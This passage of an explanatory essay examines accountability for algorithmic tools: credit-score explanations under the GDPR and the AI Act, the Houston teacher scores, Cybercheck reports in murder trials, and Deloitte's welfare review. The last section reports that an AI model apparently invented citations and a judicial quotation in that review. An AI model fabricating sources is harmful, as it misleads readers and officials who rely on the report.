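ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC removed 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, rather than the 34 it had proposed, but kept its plan to drop the source attributes and the risk-management duty. The $1.55 billion is the government's estimate of savings from the whole rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of record software, welcomed the rule in general terms.

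Both duties end on 28 December 2026. The Food and Drug Administration will still review tools that count as medical devices, but many predictive tools inside record software don't count as devices. For those, according to Nonalgorithmic, the only remaining federal safeguard is a rule against discrimination. A hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to demand them in its contract and ask for updated ones whenever the supplier updates the model. Small hospitals are likely to lose the most, since they have the least bargaining power and often have too few sepsis cases to test the score themselves.

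## Credit scores in European law: who made the decision and what must be explained

A hospital can check a sepsis score against the outcomes of thousands of patients, but a person refused a loan because of a credit score sees only that refusal and wants to know the reason. The lender may say that it bought the score from a credit agency and cannot explain it, while the agency may say that it only supplies information and that the lender made the decision. If the law accepts both answers, neither of them has to give the applicant an explanation.

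The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, has closed much of this gap with two rulings. Both concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. In 2023 the court held that a credit agency can make a decision simply by producing a score. In 2025 it set out what information the person being scored can demand. The rulings apply to conventional statistical scores as well as to AI.

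### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about consumers' creditworthiness. Its scores estimate, for example, how likely someone is to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman, known as OQ, who could not get a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

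OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which sided with SCHUFA. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to read Article 22 of the GDPR. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was automated, so the main dispute was whether a score is a "decision". The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The score affected OQ significantly because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a lender "draws strongly" on it to make,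 carry out or end a contract.

The CJEU also reasoned that, under the narrower reading SCHUFA preferred, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could have asked the lender, but lenders generally do not have the information.

### What the ruling does to responsibility

Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not just the lender, must now comply with Article 22. This means the company that knows how a score was calculated has to explain it. A borrower can get the explanation without proving negligence, which the Australian councils had to prove to get damages from S&P.

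The agency also needs a legal basis for producing the score. The CJEU treats Article 22 as a ban with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene, to give one's view and to contest the decision. The Wiesbaden court thought only the German law on scoring could authorise SCHUFA's work. It doubted that the law did so, because the law regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

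It is less clear when a lender "draws strongly" on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about what banks do. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with scores below 60, while another refuses 55% because its staff also consider income and savings. The agency sends both banks the same scores. It has probably made a decision about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not the second's, and it may not know how either bank uses the scores.

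Even the 98% refusal rate may overstate the score's effect, because the first bank might have refused most of those applicants anyway for their low incomes. To find out, someone would have to compare similar applicants with different scores, using files that only the bank has.

A bank might also try to avoid the ruling by having an employee approve each refusal. That probably would not work if the employee nearly always follows the score, because the CJEU considered whether the agency's calculation was automated, not the bank's procedure. If the employee often overruled the score, that would be better evidence that the bank does not draw strongly on it.

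### Dun & Bradstreet: what counts as an explanation

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from saying more.

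Dun & Bradstreet lost in 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the Austrian court held that this did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The agency had disclosed nothing new since losing, but the city refused on the ground that the agency had explained enough, so CK sued again.

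The second court noticed a contradiction between the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, which showed very good credit standing, and the assessment behind the refusal, which treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The company had apparently explained a different calculation from the one that led to her being refused the contract.

The court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

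The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of their personal data the agency used. The agency must give this explanation even if the calculation is complicated.

Under this standard, providing a formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. A statistician might be able to recompute the score from a formula with 40 weights, but most applicants would not be able to tell from it that they were refused the contract because of an old unpaid bill. They need to know this because the explanation is meant to help them contest the decision. The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result.

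The words "actually applied" also covered the contradiction in CK's case. If the second court confirmed the contradiction, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had reached the unfavourable result and why that result differed from the one it had shown her.

### A sample explanation

The CJEU did not provide a model letter. The following one, from an agency to an invented applicant, would probably meet its standard:

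> Dear Ms Novak, on 3 March you asked your bank for a loan of €3,000. We gave you a score of 54 out of 100, and your bank refused your application because it requires a score of at least 60. Our scores estimate how likely people are to repay, based on how past borrowers with similar records behaved. Everyone starts with 70 points. We took off 20 because our records show an unpaid electricity bill of €180 from last May, and 4 because you have lived at your address for less than a year. We added 8 because you have paid your credit card on time for three years. We used no other information about you. If our records had shown that you had paid the bill, we would have taken off 8 points instead of 20, and your score would have been 66, above your bank's limit. A longer stay at your address would have raised your score only to 58. If you send us proof that any of this is wrong, we will correct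 it and recalculate your score. You can also contest the result, tell us your view of it, and ask a member of staff to review it.

Ms Novak can now see that her address did not affect the outcome. If she paid the electricity bill last June, she knows which record to dispute and can send the receipt.

This explanation is easy to write because the invented agency adds and subtracts fixed points. In many machine-learning models, the effect of an unpaid bill depends on everything else in the file, so there are no fixed points to list. An agency using such a model could still rerun it with the bill marked as paid and report the new score. It could not simply ask a language model for plausible reasons for the refusal, because those might not be what produced the score.

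### Trade secrets

The CJEU held that if an agency considers part of an explanation secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the agency's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. The GDPR binds the data protection authorities' staff to professional secrecy and gives the authorities the power to obtain any information they need. The reviewers of the Surgisphere data had no such power, so their inquiry ended when the company refused to cooperate.

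Austrian law had normally denied people access when access would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU ruled this out because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. Protecting a secret may justify withholding some information, but not all of it.

In Ms Novak's case, the agency might object that a competitor could collect hundreds of such letters and reconstruct its points system. An authority could then let the agency leave out the points and tell her only what she most needs to know, that she would have passed if its records had shown the bill as paid.

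Weighing each case separately is fair but slow, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for as long as CK did. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian court and the CJEU's ruling, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. For a credit score, this would usually be the lender. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk AI systems listed in an annex to the Act. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* notes. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then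 explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so a lender could not avoid it by showing that an employee made the final decision. But the lender might be able to explain only that the score was 54 and its cutoff was 60. The applicant would still need the GDPR to find out from the agency why the score was 54.

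The new right has had little practical force so far. Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a later amending law, kept that date but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk. Until then, a lender can argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk and that Article 86 therefore does not cover it.

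The amended Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

A court in Sofia has already asked the CJEU about Article 86 in two cases. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025) describes the first, in which a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills and he argued that he had a right to an explanation because the company had calculated the charges automatically. In the second, described by EU Law Radar, the court asks whether software that helps an expert prepare a report for a court is a high-risk AI system.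 Both cases were still pending in May 2026, when Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote that neither could yet succeed under Article 86.

The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings therefore remain the stronger protection, but they depend on the wording of the GDPR, which the European Commission proposed changing in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that the EU's legislators were still negotiating these changes after the AI Act amendments had taken effect.

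### Houston: a different remedy for a secret formula

The Houston school district also relied on purchased scores with a secret formula, but the American court approached the conflict differently. The district argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas accepted this but held that the secrets did not justify violating employees' rights. The court wrote that if a public body bases dismissals on an algorithm too secret for a fair hearing, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

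European law requires the supplier to explain the score. The Houston court's reasoning would instead require the recipient to stop using it. The Houston case settled before that remedy could be tested at trial.

The American court also required more than an explanation. It relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory reported traces of cocaine in their urine. The controllers knew the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but they still won because the samples no longer existed and could not be retested. The court reasoned that teachers likewise needed a way to test their scores. Ms Novak's letter would not meet this standard, because she can check the arithmetic but not whether the agency deducts 20 points from everyone with an unpaid bill.

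Even expert help may not be enough. The teachers' expert had far more access to the computer code than a teacher would get, but still could not reproduce the scores.

The Houston court's protection is stronger than the GDPR's but much narrower. It comes from the constitutional right to due process, which limits government bodies, so a customer could not use it against a private bank. The teachers also first had to show that their contracts gave them a protected interest in their jobs. The GDPR covers private companies and does not require an existing contract.

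The two courts also looked at different evidence of how much a score mattered. Houston's school district said the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The court did not believe an officer could freely ignore it, given the district's 85% target for removing teachers rated ineffective. In practice, 20% to 25% of those teachers left in each of the three years for which the district reported figures. That is far below the "almost all cases" in which German banks refused loans to applicants with low scores. A European judge who looked at outcomes might therefore doubt that Houston drew strongly on the scores, while one who looked at its policy would probably conclude that it did.

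### An explained score can still be wrong

Ms Novak's letter could be true in every detail even if the score poorly predicted whether she would repay. For example, people with one small unpaid bill might default hardly more often than anyone else, while the agency deducts far too many points for it. The letter would not show this. To find out, someone would have to compare many borrowers' scores with their repayments, as the Michigan researchers compared sepsis scores with diagnoses.

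The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas distinguished between whether a score was accurate and whether it measured good teaching. It considered a score accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly, with the right data and working software. The teachers lost on the second question. Their own expert had agreed that there was fairly good evidence of a link between the scores and teachers' effect on test results, and the court held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" that produce only marginal benefits. Houston could therefore have published everything and continued to dismiss teachers using a crude measure.

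One reply is that explanations catch mistakes that a test of overall accuracy would miss. A scoring system that works well for a million borrowers still gets the score wrong for a borrower whose file contains a neighbour's debt. She is the person most likely to recognise the mistake, if someone tells her the debt counted against her.

Another reply is that European law deals with accuracy separately. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU said that a national law authorising automated decisions must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to minimise errors, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. The German law on scoring also requires the data to be demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised method. These rules answer the objection only if someone enforces them. A borrower cannot tell from her own file whether they were followed, but a data protection authority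 can demand the records of thousands of borrowers to check.

An authority could use the list of other people's scores that the Austrian expert proposed to check whether the agency treated people with the same data alike, and so whether it had described its rule truthfully. But a consistent rule may still predict badly, so the authority would also need to know who repaid.

For applicants like Ms Novak, that information barely exists. If banks refuse almost everyone who scores below 60, few people with such scores get a loan they could repay. An agency can show that borrowers who score 65 default more often than those who score 85, but it has to extrapolate to applicants who score 54. To test the score where it does the most harm, a bank would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse and see how many repaid.

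## Cybercheck: AI reports offered as evidence in murder cases

Several men charged with murder in Akron, Ohio, asked how a program called Cybercheck had placed them near the killing. The prosecutors could not tell them because they had only the program's finished report. Cybercheck's supplier, the Canadian company Global Intelligence, kept the software secret and did not retain most of the data.

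### What the company sold

Global Intelligence said that Cybercheck used more than 700 algorithms and only public data to work out where a person had been, according to Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024). An investigator entered basic case details into an online portal. The software then assembled the suspect's "cyber profile" of names, email addresses, phone numbers and other online identifiers, and looked for wireless networks that devices with this profile had contacted. The police received a short report with a place, a time and an accuracy percentage. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that no human took part between the request and the report.

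Police could buy Cybercheck for as little as $309 a case. Akron agreed to pay $25,000 for 50 cases and 40 hours of "real time intelligence", according to a 2024 NBC News article republished by the AI Incident Database. Mosher testified in November 2022 that 345 agencies had used Cybercheck for about 24,000 searches since 2017. A 2023 New York court decision, citing prosecutors, put the number of agencies at nearly 300.

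### The Rankin case

In April 2021 prosecutors in Summit County, which includes Akron, charged Javion Rankin and two others with aggravated murder and other crimes. According to the Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Rankin* (2024), the prosecutors gave the defence a Cybercheck report in May 2023 that placed Rankin's cyber profile near the scene close to the time of the murder.

On 1 June Rankin asked the trial judge to order the prosecutors and Mosher to produce the software, its sources and the data behind the report's accuracy figures. He argued that his expert needed them to prepare for trial and that his lawyers needed them to decide whether to challenge the evidence. On 9 June the judge ordered the prosecutors to hand over the software and all the data and methods behind the report. Four days later the prosecutors replied that they would provide everything except the software, which they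 did not have and could not get. They added that Rankin's expert could challenge the report without it. On 21 June the judge excluded the report and the related testimony.

The appeals court reversed this ruling in September 2024 without deciding whether Cybercheck worked. The trial judge had tried to replicate the report's findings on Google and included images from the searches in the ruling, but judges may not investigate the facts themselves. The judge had also failed to consider whether the prosecutors could comply, or whether a milder penalty would be enough. The appeals court sent the case back for a new decision.

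A week earlier, in *State v. Carr* (2024), the same court, the Ohio Court of Appeals, had reversed a similar ruling in the case of two brothers. The trial judge had given the prosecutors only 48 hours to produce the software, and nobody had subpoenaed Mosher. He had testified that he would not "blindly send" it to anyone, even under a protective order, but in another case he had offered to spend days showing the defendant's experts how it worked.

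Ohio prosecutors must disclose certain evidence that they hold or that is "reasonably available" to them. In *Carr* the court left open whether a supplier's code meets this test. It noted that only law enforcement can use Cybercheck, so one could argue that the company acts for the state. If the code does not meet the test, prosecutors can avoid disclosing a method by buying the conclusion from a company that keeps the method secret. The European court closed a similar gap for credit scores. Requiring disclosure of the code would be hard on prosecutors who cannot get it, but the police could insist on access for the defence before they buy a report.

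Access to the code would not have been enough, because Cybercheck did not record where it found its data or how it linked one item to another. Mosher testified that it kept only data it classified as relevant, so it discarded information that might contradict its conclusion, which a defendant would most want to see. He said keeping everything would take zettabytes of storage, but a court filing in another Akron case described a search through 1.1 petabytes, about a millionth of a zettabyte. Copies of the pages that supported the conclusion would presumably have taken up far less.

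### Could a trained investigator get the same result?

Mosher answered that Cybercheck did not need to show how it reached its results because its sources were public. At Adarus Black's murder trial, he testified that a skilled investigator with the report would "come up with the exact same results". If this were true, a defendant could hire such an investigator to check the report, and the code could stay secret.

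People who tried to confirm details from the reports often failed:

- Defence experts in an Akron robbery and murder case could not find the social media accounts that the report cited.
- An Ohio state investigator served a search warrant on an email provider, which replied that the address in the report had never existed.
- Detectives in Aurora, Colorado, visited a house where Cybercheck had located a router. Someone who had lived there for more than 20 years had never had a router by that name.
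- Prosecutors in Midland County, Texas, could not find the printer that a suspect's device had supposedly contacted.

Some of these failures could have innocent explanations, since people delete accounts and replace printers. But Rob Lee and colleagues at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company whose courses Mosher had taken, reviewed Cybercheck reports and Mosher's testimony for Wired and thought it highly unlikely that all the information came from public sources. An analyst can learn that a phone contacted a particular wireless network only by intercepting the signal or having the logs of the phone or the network, and neither is public.

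Lee's team did not inspect the software, so it could not rule out that Cybercheck used a source the team did not know about. But if Cybercheck did, an ordinary investigator could not repeat its work. Global Intelligence replied that analysts working with the police were manually replicating its findings, but did not explain how they could do this without the logs.

The case of Phillip Mendoza provided an accidental test of Cybercheck. Akron police suspected him of a shooting on 2 August 2020 that killed a toddler, but phone location data from Sprint and Google did not place him there. His lawyer, Donald Malarcik, found that a police employee had apparently entered the wrong date. Cybercheck reported that Mendoza's profile had been at the scene on 20 August, claiming 93.13% accuracy. It later produced a second report, identical except for the corrected date.

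The company stands by both reports and says it is not uncommon to find the same profile and device at a location on different dates. But both reports can be right only if Mendoza's profile contacted the same networks at the same time of day, for the same length of time, on two dates 18 days apart. More likely, the result did not depend on the date. In that case, the second report was not evidence that he was there on the night of the shooting, because the police would have received it wherever he was.

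The accuracy percentages are also hard to interpret. Mosher testified that in 2,900 searches for suspects' locations, only one person turned out not to be where Cybercheck said. Yet the reports in three cases had accuracy ratings between 93.13% and 98.2%. If these ratings were typical and gave the chance that a location was right, about 50 to 200 of the 2,900 searches should have been wrong. To count the errors, someone would need to know where each suspect was.

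Cybercheck was sometimes right. Police in South Elgin, Illinois, received a report that an abducted girl and her mother were in Oregon, and later learned that the two had lived there. But the report contained no supporting evidence, so a sergeant could not use it to get a search warrant. A shop worker in North Carolina eventually recognised the mother from a television programme.

### The founder's testimony

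Because the software was secret, courts had to rely heavily on Mosher's account of it. Defence lawyers accused him of lying under oath. He told a Colorado court in April 2023 that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases. Canadian prosecutors said he had not testified in either. In one, the defendant was a relative of Mosher's who pleaded guilty on the first day of the trial. In the other, nobody had charged the supposed defendant. Prosecutors in Colorado later dropped their case without giving a public reason.

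Global Intelligence told Wired that Mosher felt he had to mention all his involvement with courts, including statements he provided for investigations. A Summit County prosecutor also defended him, calling the matter "more of a lost-in-translation issue" than an impropriety.

Mosher also gave conflicting testimony about peer review, NBC News reported. He said at two Akron hearings that nobody had peer-reviewed the software, then said at a third that the University of Saskatchewan had. When a judge ordered him to produce the study, he sent a 47-page document that appeared to be instructions. The university confirmed it had a research contract with the company but said that it did not write the document and that the research was never peer-reviewed. In autumn 2024 the county sheriff's office confirmed it was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath.

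### What happened to the cases

Wired identified 13 cases in which prosecutors intended to use Cybercheck reports at trial. The table shows some of the best documented.

| Defendant | Cybercheck evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adarus Black, Ohio | Admitted without a defence challenge | Murder conviction, upheld on appeal |
| Salah Mahdi, Ohio | Admitted without a defence challenge | Murder conviction, upheld on appeal |
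| Phillip Mendoza, Ohio | Prosecutors withdrew it two days before a hearing on its reliability | Pleaded guilty, at least 15 years in prison |
| Javion Rankin, Ohio | Judge excluded it, appeals court reversed | Returned to the trial court in September 2024 |
| Demetrius and Demonte Carr, Ohio | Judge excluded it, appeals court reversed | Returned to the trial court in September 2024 |
| Sergio Cerna, Texas | Prosecutors withdrew it during a hearing | Convicted, life in prison |

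In New York, a judge barred a Cybercheck report in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that the software was reliable or well accepted.

The two murder convictions rested on more than Cybercheck. The Ohio Court of Appeals (2023) described phone records, DNA on a spent casing and an eyewitness identification in the case against Mahdi, who received 28 years to life. Brad Gessner, chief counsel of the Summit County prosecutor's office, said that Cybercheck's findings in the cases that went to trial matched what detectives had found. That agreement is weak support for Cybercheck if the police gave the software the suspect's name and the place to look, as they did in Mendoza's case, because the findings are then not independent of what the police already believed.

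By autumn 2024 the Summit County office had withdrawn Cybercheck evidence in four cases, including Mendoza's. Before using the reports, it had asked the cybercrime unit of Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation for an opinion, and the unit had said the technology made sense. The bureau then signed its own $30,000 trial contract for Cybercheck in August 2023, received no results in many of its cases, and decided not to sign another.

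State police in New York cited Cybercheck when they charged Edward Holley with a 2003 murder. *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reported that the special prosecutor had not relied on Cybercheck. In *People v. Holley*, the Orange County Court set his trial for March 2025 and considered a different secret program, the DNA software TrueAllele, which his lawyers also wanted to exclude.

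### How judges screen expert evidence

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that offers the expert to show that, more likely than not:

- the testimony will help the jury
- it rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the expert applied them reliably to the case

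Judges often consider these points at a Daubert hearing, named after a 1993 Supreme Court decision. Many states have similar rules. New York instead uses the older Frye test, which asks whether scientists in the field generally accept the method. Proprietary software can pass this test. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld the use of TrueAllele after a Frye hearing.

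Cybercheck went through only one Daubert hearing, in Cerna's case in Texas, and the prosecutor withdrew the evidence before the defence could question Mosher. In the two Ohio trials that ended in murder convictions, the defence never challenged the reports. Judges usually exclude evidence only when a party objects, so even a strict test does not protect a defendant whose lawyer does not invoke it.

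If no expert testifies, Rule 702 may not apply. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a witness who pressed the button on a facial recognition system but doesn't know how it works. The witness only reports what the screen showed and offers no expert opinion. A party can also submit a computer's output with a certificate under Rule 902(13), but the certificate establishes only that the output is authentic, not that it is accurate.

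The rule against hearsay generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people said out of court. The committee thinks the rule probably does not cover AI. The usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the original speaker, which a lawyer cannot do with software.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The version it published in August 2025 would have applied the four requirements above to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of simple scientific instruments, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. After public comments, the committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 to cover only AI. Under the revised rule, a party would have to notify its opponent in advance and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances,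 the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

According to a note to the draft, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators have access. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them unless an expert can show that the system has a low error rate, for example through validation studies. Computational reliabilists would probably approve of that exception.

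Cybercheck would do badly on most of these points, but Rule 707 would not have kept it out of the Akron trials. Federal rules do not bind state courts, and the Ohio prosecutors did offer an expert, Mosher himself. State judges could still use the note as a checklist when applying their own rules.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, which support the rule, told the committee that parties are already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also endorsed the rule, arguing that AI outputs often work like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

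One opponent who submitted testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January called such cases improbable, since offering AI output without an expert would be risky for the party. Others objected to the term "machine-generated", which covers much more than AI. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. The fear is that parties would read it as permission to omit an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply is convincing, and the May draft further weakens the objection by normally requiring an expert.

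The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposes expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, which no current rule squarely forbids. Under his proposal, judges would treat ChatGPT's statement much like one from an absent person, but could still admit AI statements that warrant admission. Philosophers who think that only people can give testimony might object, but a court could adopt the procedure without deciding whether a model asserts anything. The court would still need to tell reliable AI statements from unreliable ones, and the committee's questions about validation and records would help it do so.

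The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revised draft for comment until it had consulted technology experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project. The states have not agreed on a solution either, according to Bellin.

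## Invented sources in government documents: Deloitte's Australian review and the US grant notices

Cybercheck's reports gave defendants few sources that anyone could look up. Two government documents from 2025 and 2026 did list their sources, but readers found that some of those sources did not exist. The first was a review that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for an Australian department. The second was a pair of notices from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that set new conditions for grants. Anyone with a library catalogue can expose an invented citation, even without the data or analysis behind a document, but it is harder to tell what the citation implies about the rest of the document.

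### The review of Australia's welfare penalties

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) uses software to penalise jobseekers who do not meet their obligations, under rules called the Targeted Compliance Framework. In December 2024 it hired Deloitte to review the system. According to Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, the review focused on whether the software's rules could be traced to law and policy.

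DEWR had good reason to ask, because the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that agencies had unlawfully cancelled people's income support under the framework. The subtitle of the Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes the problem as "when the law is changed but the system isn't".

The last stage of the review was hurried. On 1 July 2025, according to emails released by DEWR, an official proposed that the department send any final comments by the end of 2 July and that Deloitte go through them on 3 July. The 237-page final report is dated 4 July.

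Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law, with a book he had never heard of. Its title suggested a subject outside her field. Rudge told the Associated Press (2025) that the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors, including references to non-existent research and a made-up quotation attributed to a federal court judgment. He considered the quotation the most serious error because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

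Rudge could recognize the invented reference without Deloitte's data because he knew his colleague's work. A reader who didn't know that work would probably have found the reference reassuring. Rudge called his colleagues' names "tokens of legitimacy". An invented citation gives a false appearance of expert agreement, which Goldman counted as evidence for trusting a source.

### The correction, the disclosure and the refund

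The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in late August, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025). On 3 October DEWR published a corrected version without the invented references or the false quotation. It disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, which provides OpenAI's language models through Microsoft's cloud.

DEWR's web page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described the changes to the report as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". This omitted errors in the report's summary of the Amato court case, which Deloitte acknowledged in an update note reproduced in Willison's *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI* (2025). Amato was a challenge to Robodebt, an earlier scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. Deloitte also corrected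 citations in a shorter companion document, and DEWR replaced the main report again in February 2026 with further corrections.

*Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors* identifies the model as GPT-4o and says DEWR held the licence and hosted the tool on its own cloud account. But Deloitte did not at first tell the department it had used AI, according to a press report copied on the blog amediadragon (2025). A department can therefore supply an AI tool without knowing which parts of a report came from it.

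In a letter of apology to the head of the department, the chief executive of Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letter did not mention AI, and Deloitte had also declined to tell the Associated Press whether AI had caused the errors. The firm's published disclosure covered its use of AI but not the cause of the mistakes, though an AI model is the most likely origin of the non-existent book attributed to a real professor.

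Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its A$440,000 fee. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, thought it should repay everything.

### Did the findings survive?

Deloitte wrote that the changes "in no way impact or affect" the report's findings and recommendations, and DEWR agreed that the substance stood. Rudge argued that the replaced references showed the claims had never rested on evidence.

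Deloitte could be right about much of the report. Suppose the reviewers found a rule in the software that suspended payments after two missed appointments, and nobody could show them a policy that authorised it. That finding would rest on the software and the policy documents, so deleting a non-existent book from the reference list would not change it.

The claim is less convincing for the passages about law. The department wanted to know whether its system followed the law, and the first version of the report misquoted a judge and misdescribed a case about automated welfare decisions. Any finding that relied on those passages needed to be checked again. Deloitte could have listed each invented source, the sentence it supported, and any finding that depended on that sentence. Instead, Deloitte only gave an assurance in its update note that nothing had changed, so readers had to accept another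 conclusion without seeing how Deloitte had reached it.

Rudge's argument about how the report was written is strong. If Deloitte found a reference only after a reader had exposed the first one as fake, the new reference cannot be where the claim came from. But a carelessly cited claim can still be true. An experienced consultant may know that a certain kind of software often stops matching the law, write that down from memory, and let a language model fill in the footnote. To check the claim, someone has to read the new sources and see whether they support it.

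An academic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) said that nobody could trust the recommendations because an AI had done the core analysis. That goes too far, since a model might trace rules to laws accurately. DEWR could test this by having its own lawyers trace a random sample of 50 rules by hand and comparing their results with the AI's.

In its apology, Deloitte admitted that its staff had not followed the firm's review process. That is a better reason to doubt the findings than its use of AI, because the process that should have caught an invented book should also have caught mistakes in the analysis. Deloitte then needed to show that the findings were sound, and a sentence in an update note was not enough.

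### New terms for consultants

The Australian government has since tightened its terms for consultants. Under its AI plan for the public service, firms on two government-wide supplier panels must declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. The plan also provides for contract clauses that make consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they used generative AI.

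The Department of Finance added AI clauses to the standard work orders for these panels. Consultants may use AI only with the agency's consent. They must use systems the agency has approved, check the quality of the outputs, and keep detailed records of AI use.

Unlike the GSA clause in the US, these terms clearly cover a report that a consultant writes with AI. The duty to keep records is probably the most useful part. If it had applied to Deloitte, DEWR could have asked which passages the model had drafted and who had checked them. Requiring consent and approval would have helped less, since DEWR apparently provided the tool. A duty to check quality also achieves little by itself, because Deloitte already had review processes that its staff did not follow. However, it does make it easier to treat a failure to check as a breach of contract.

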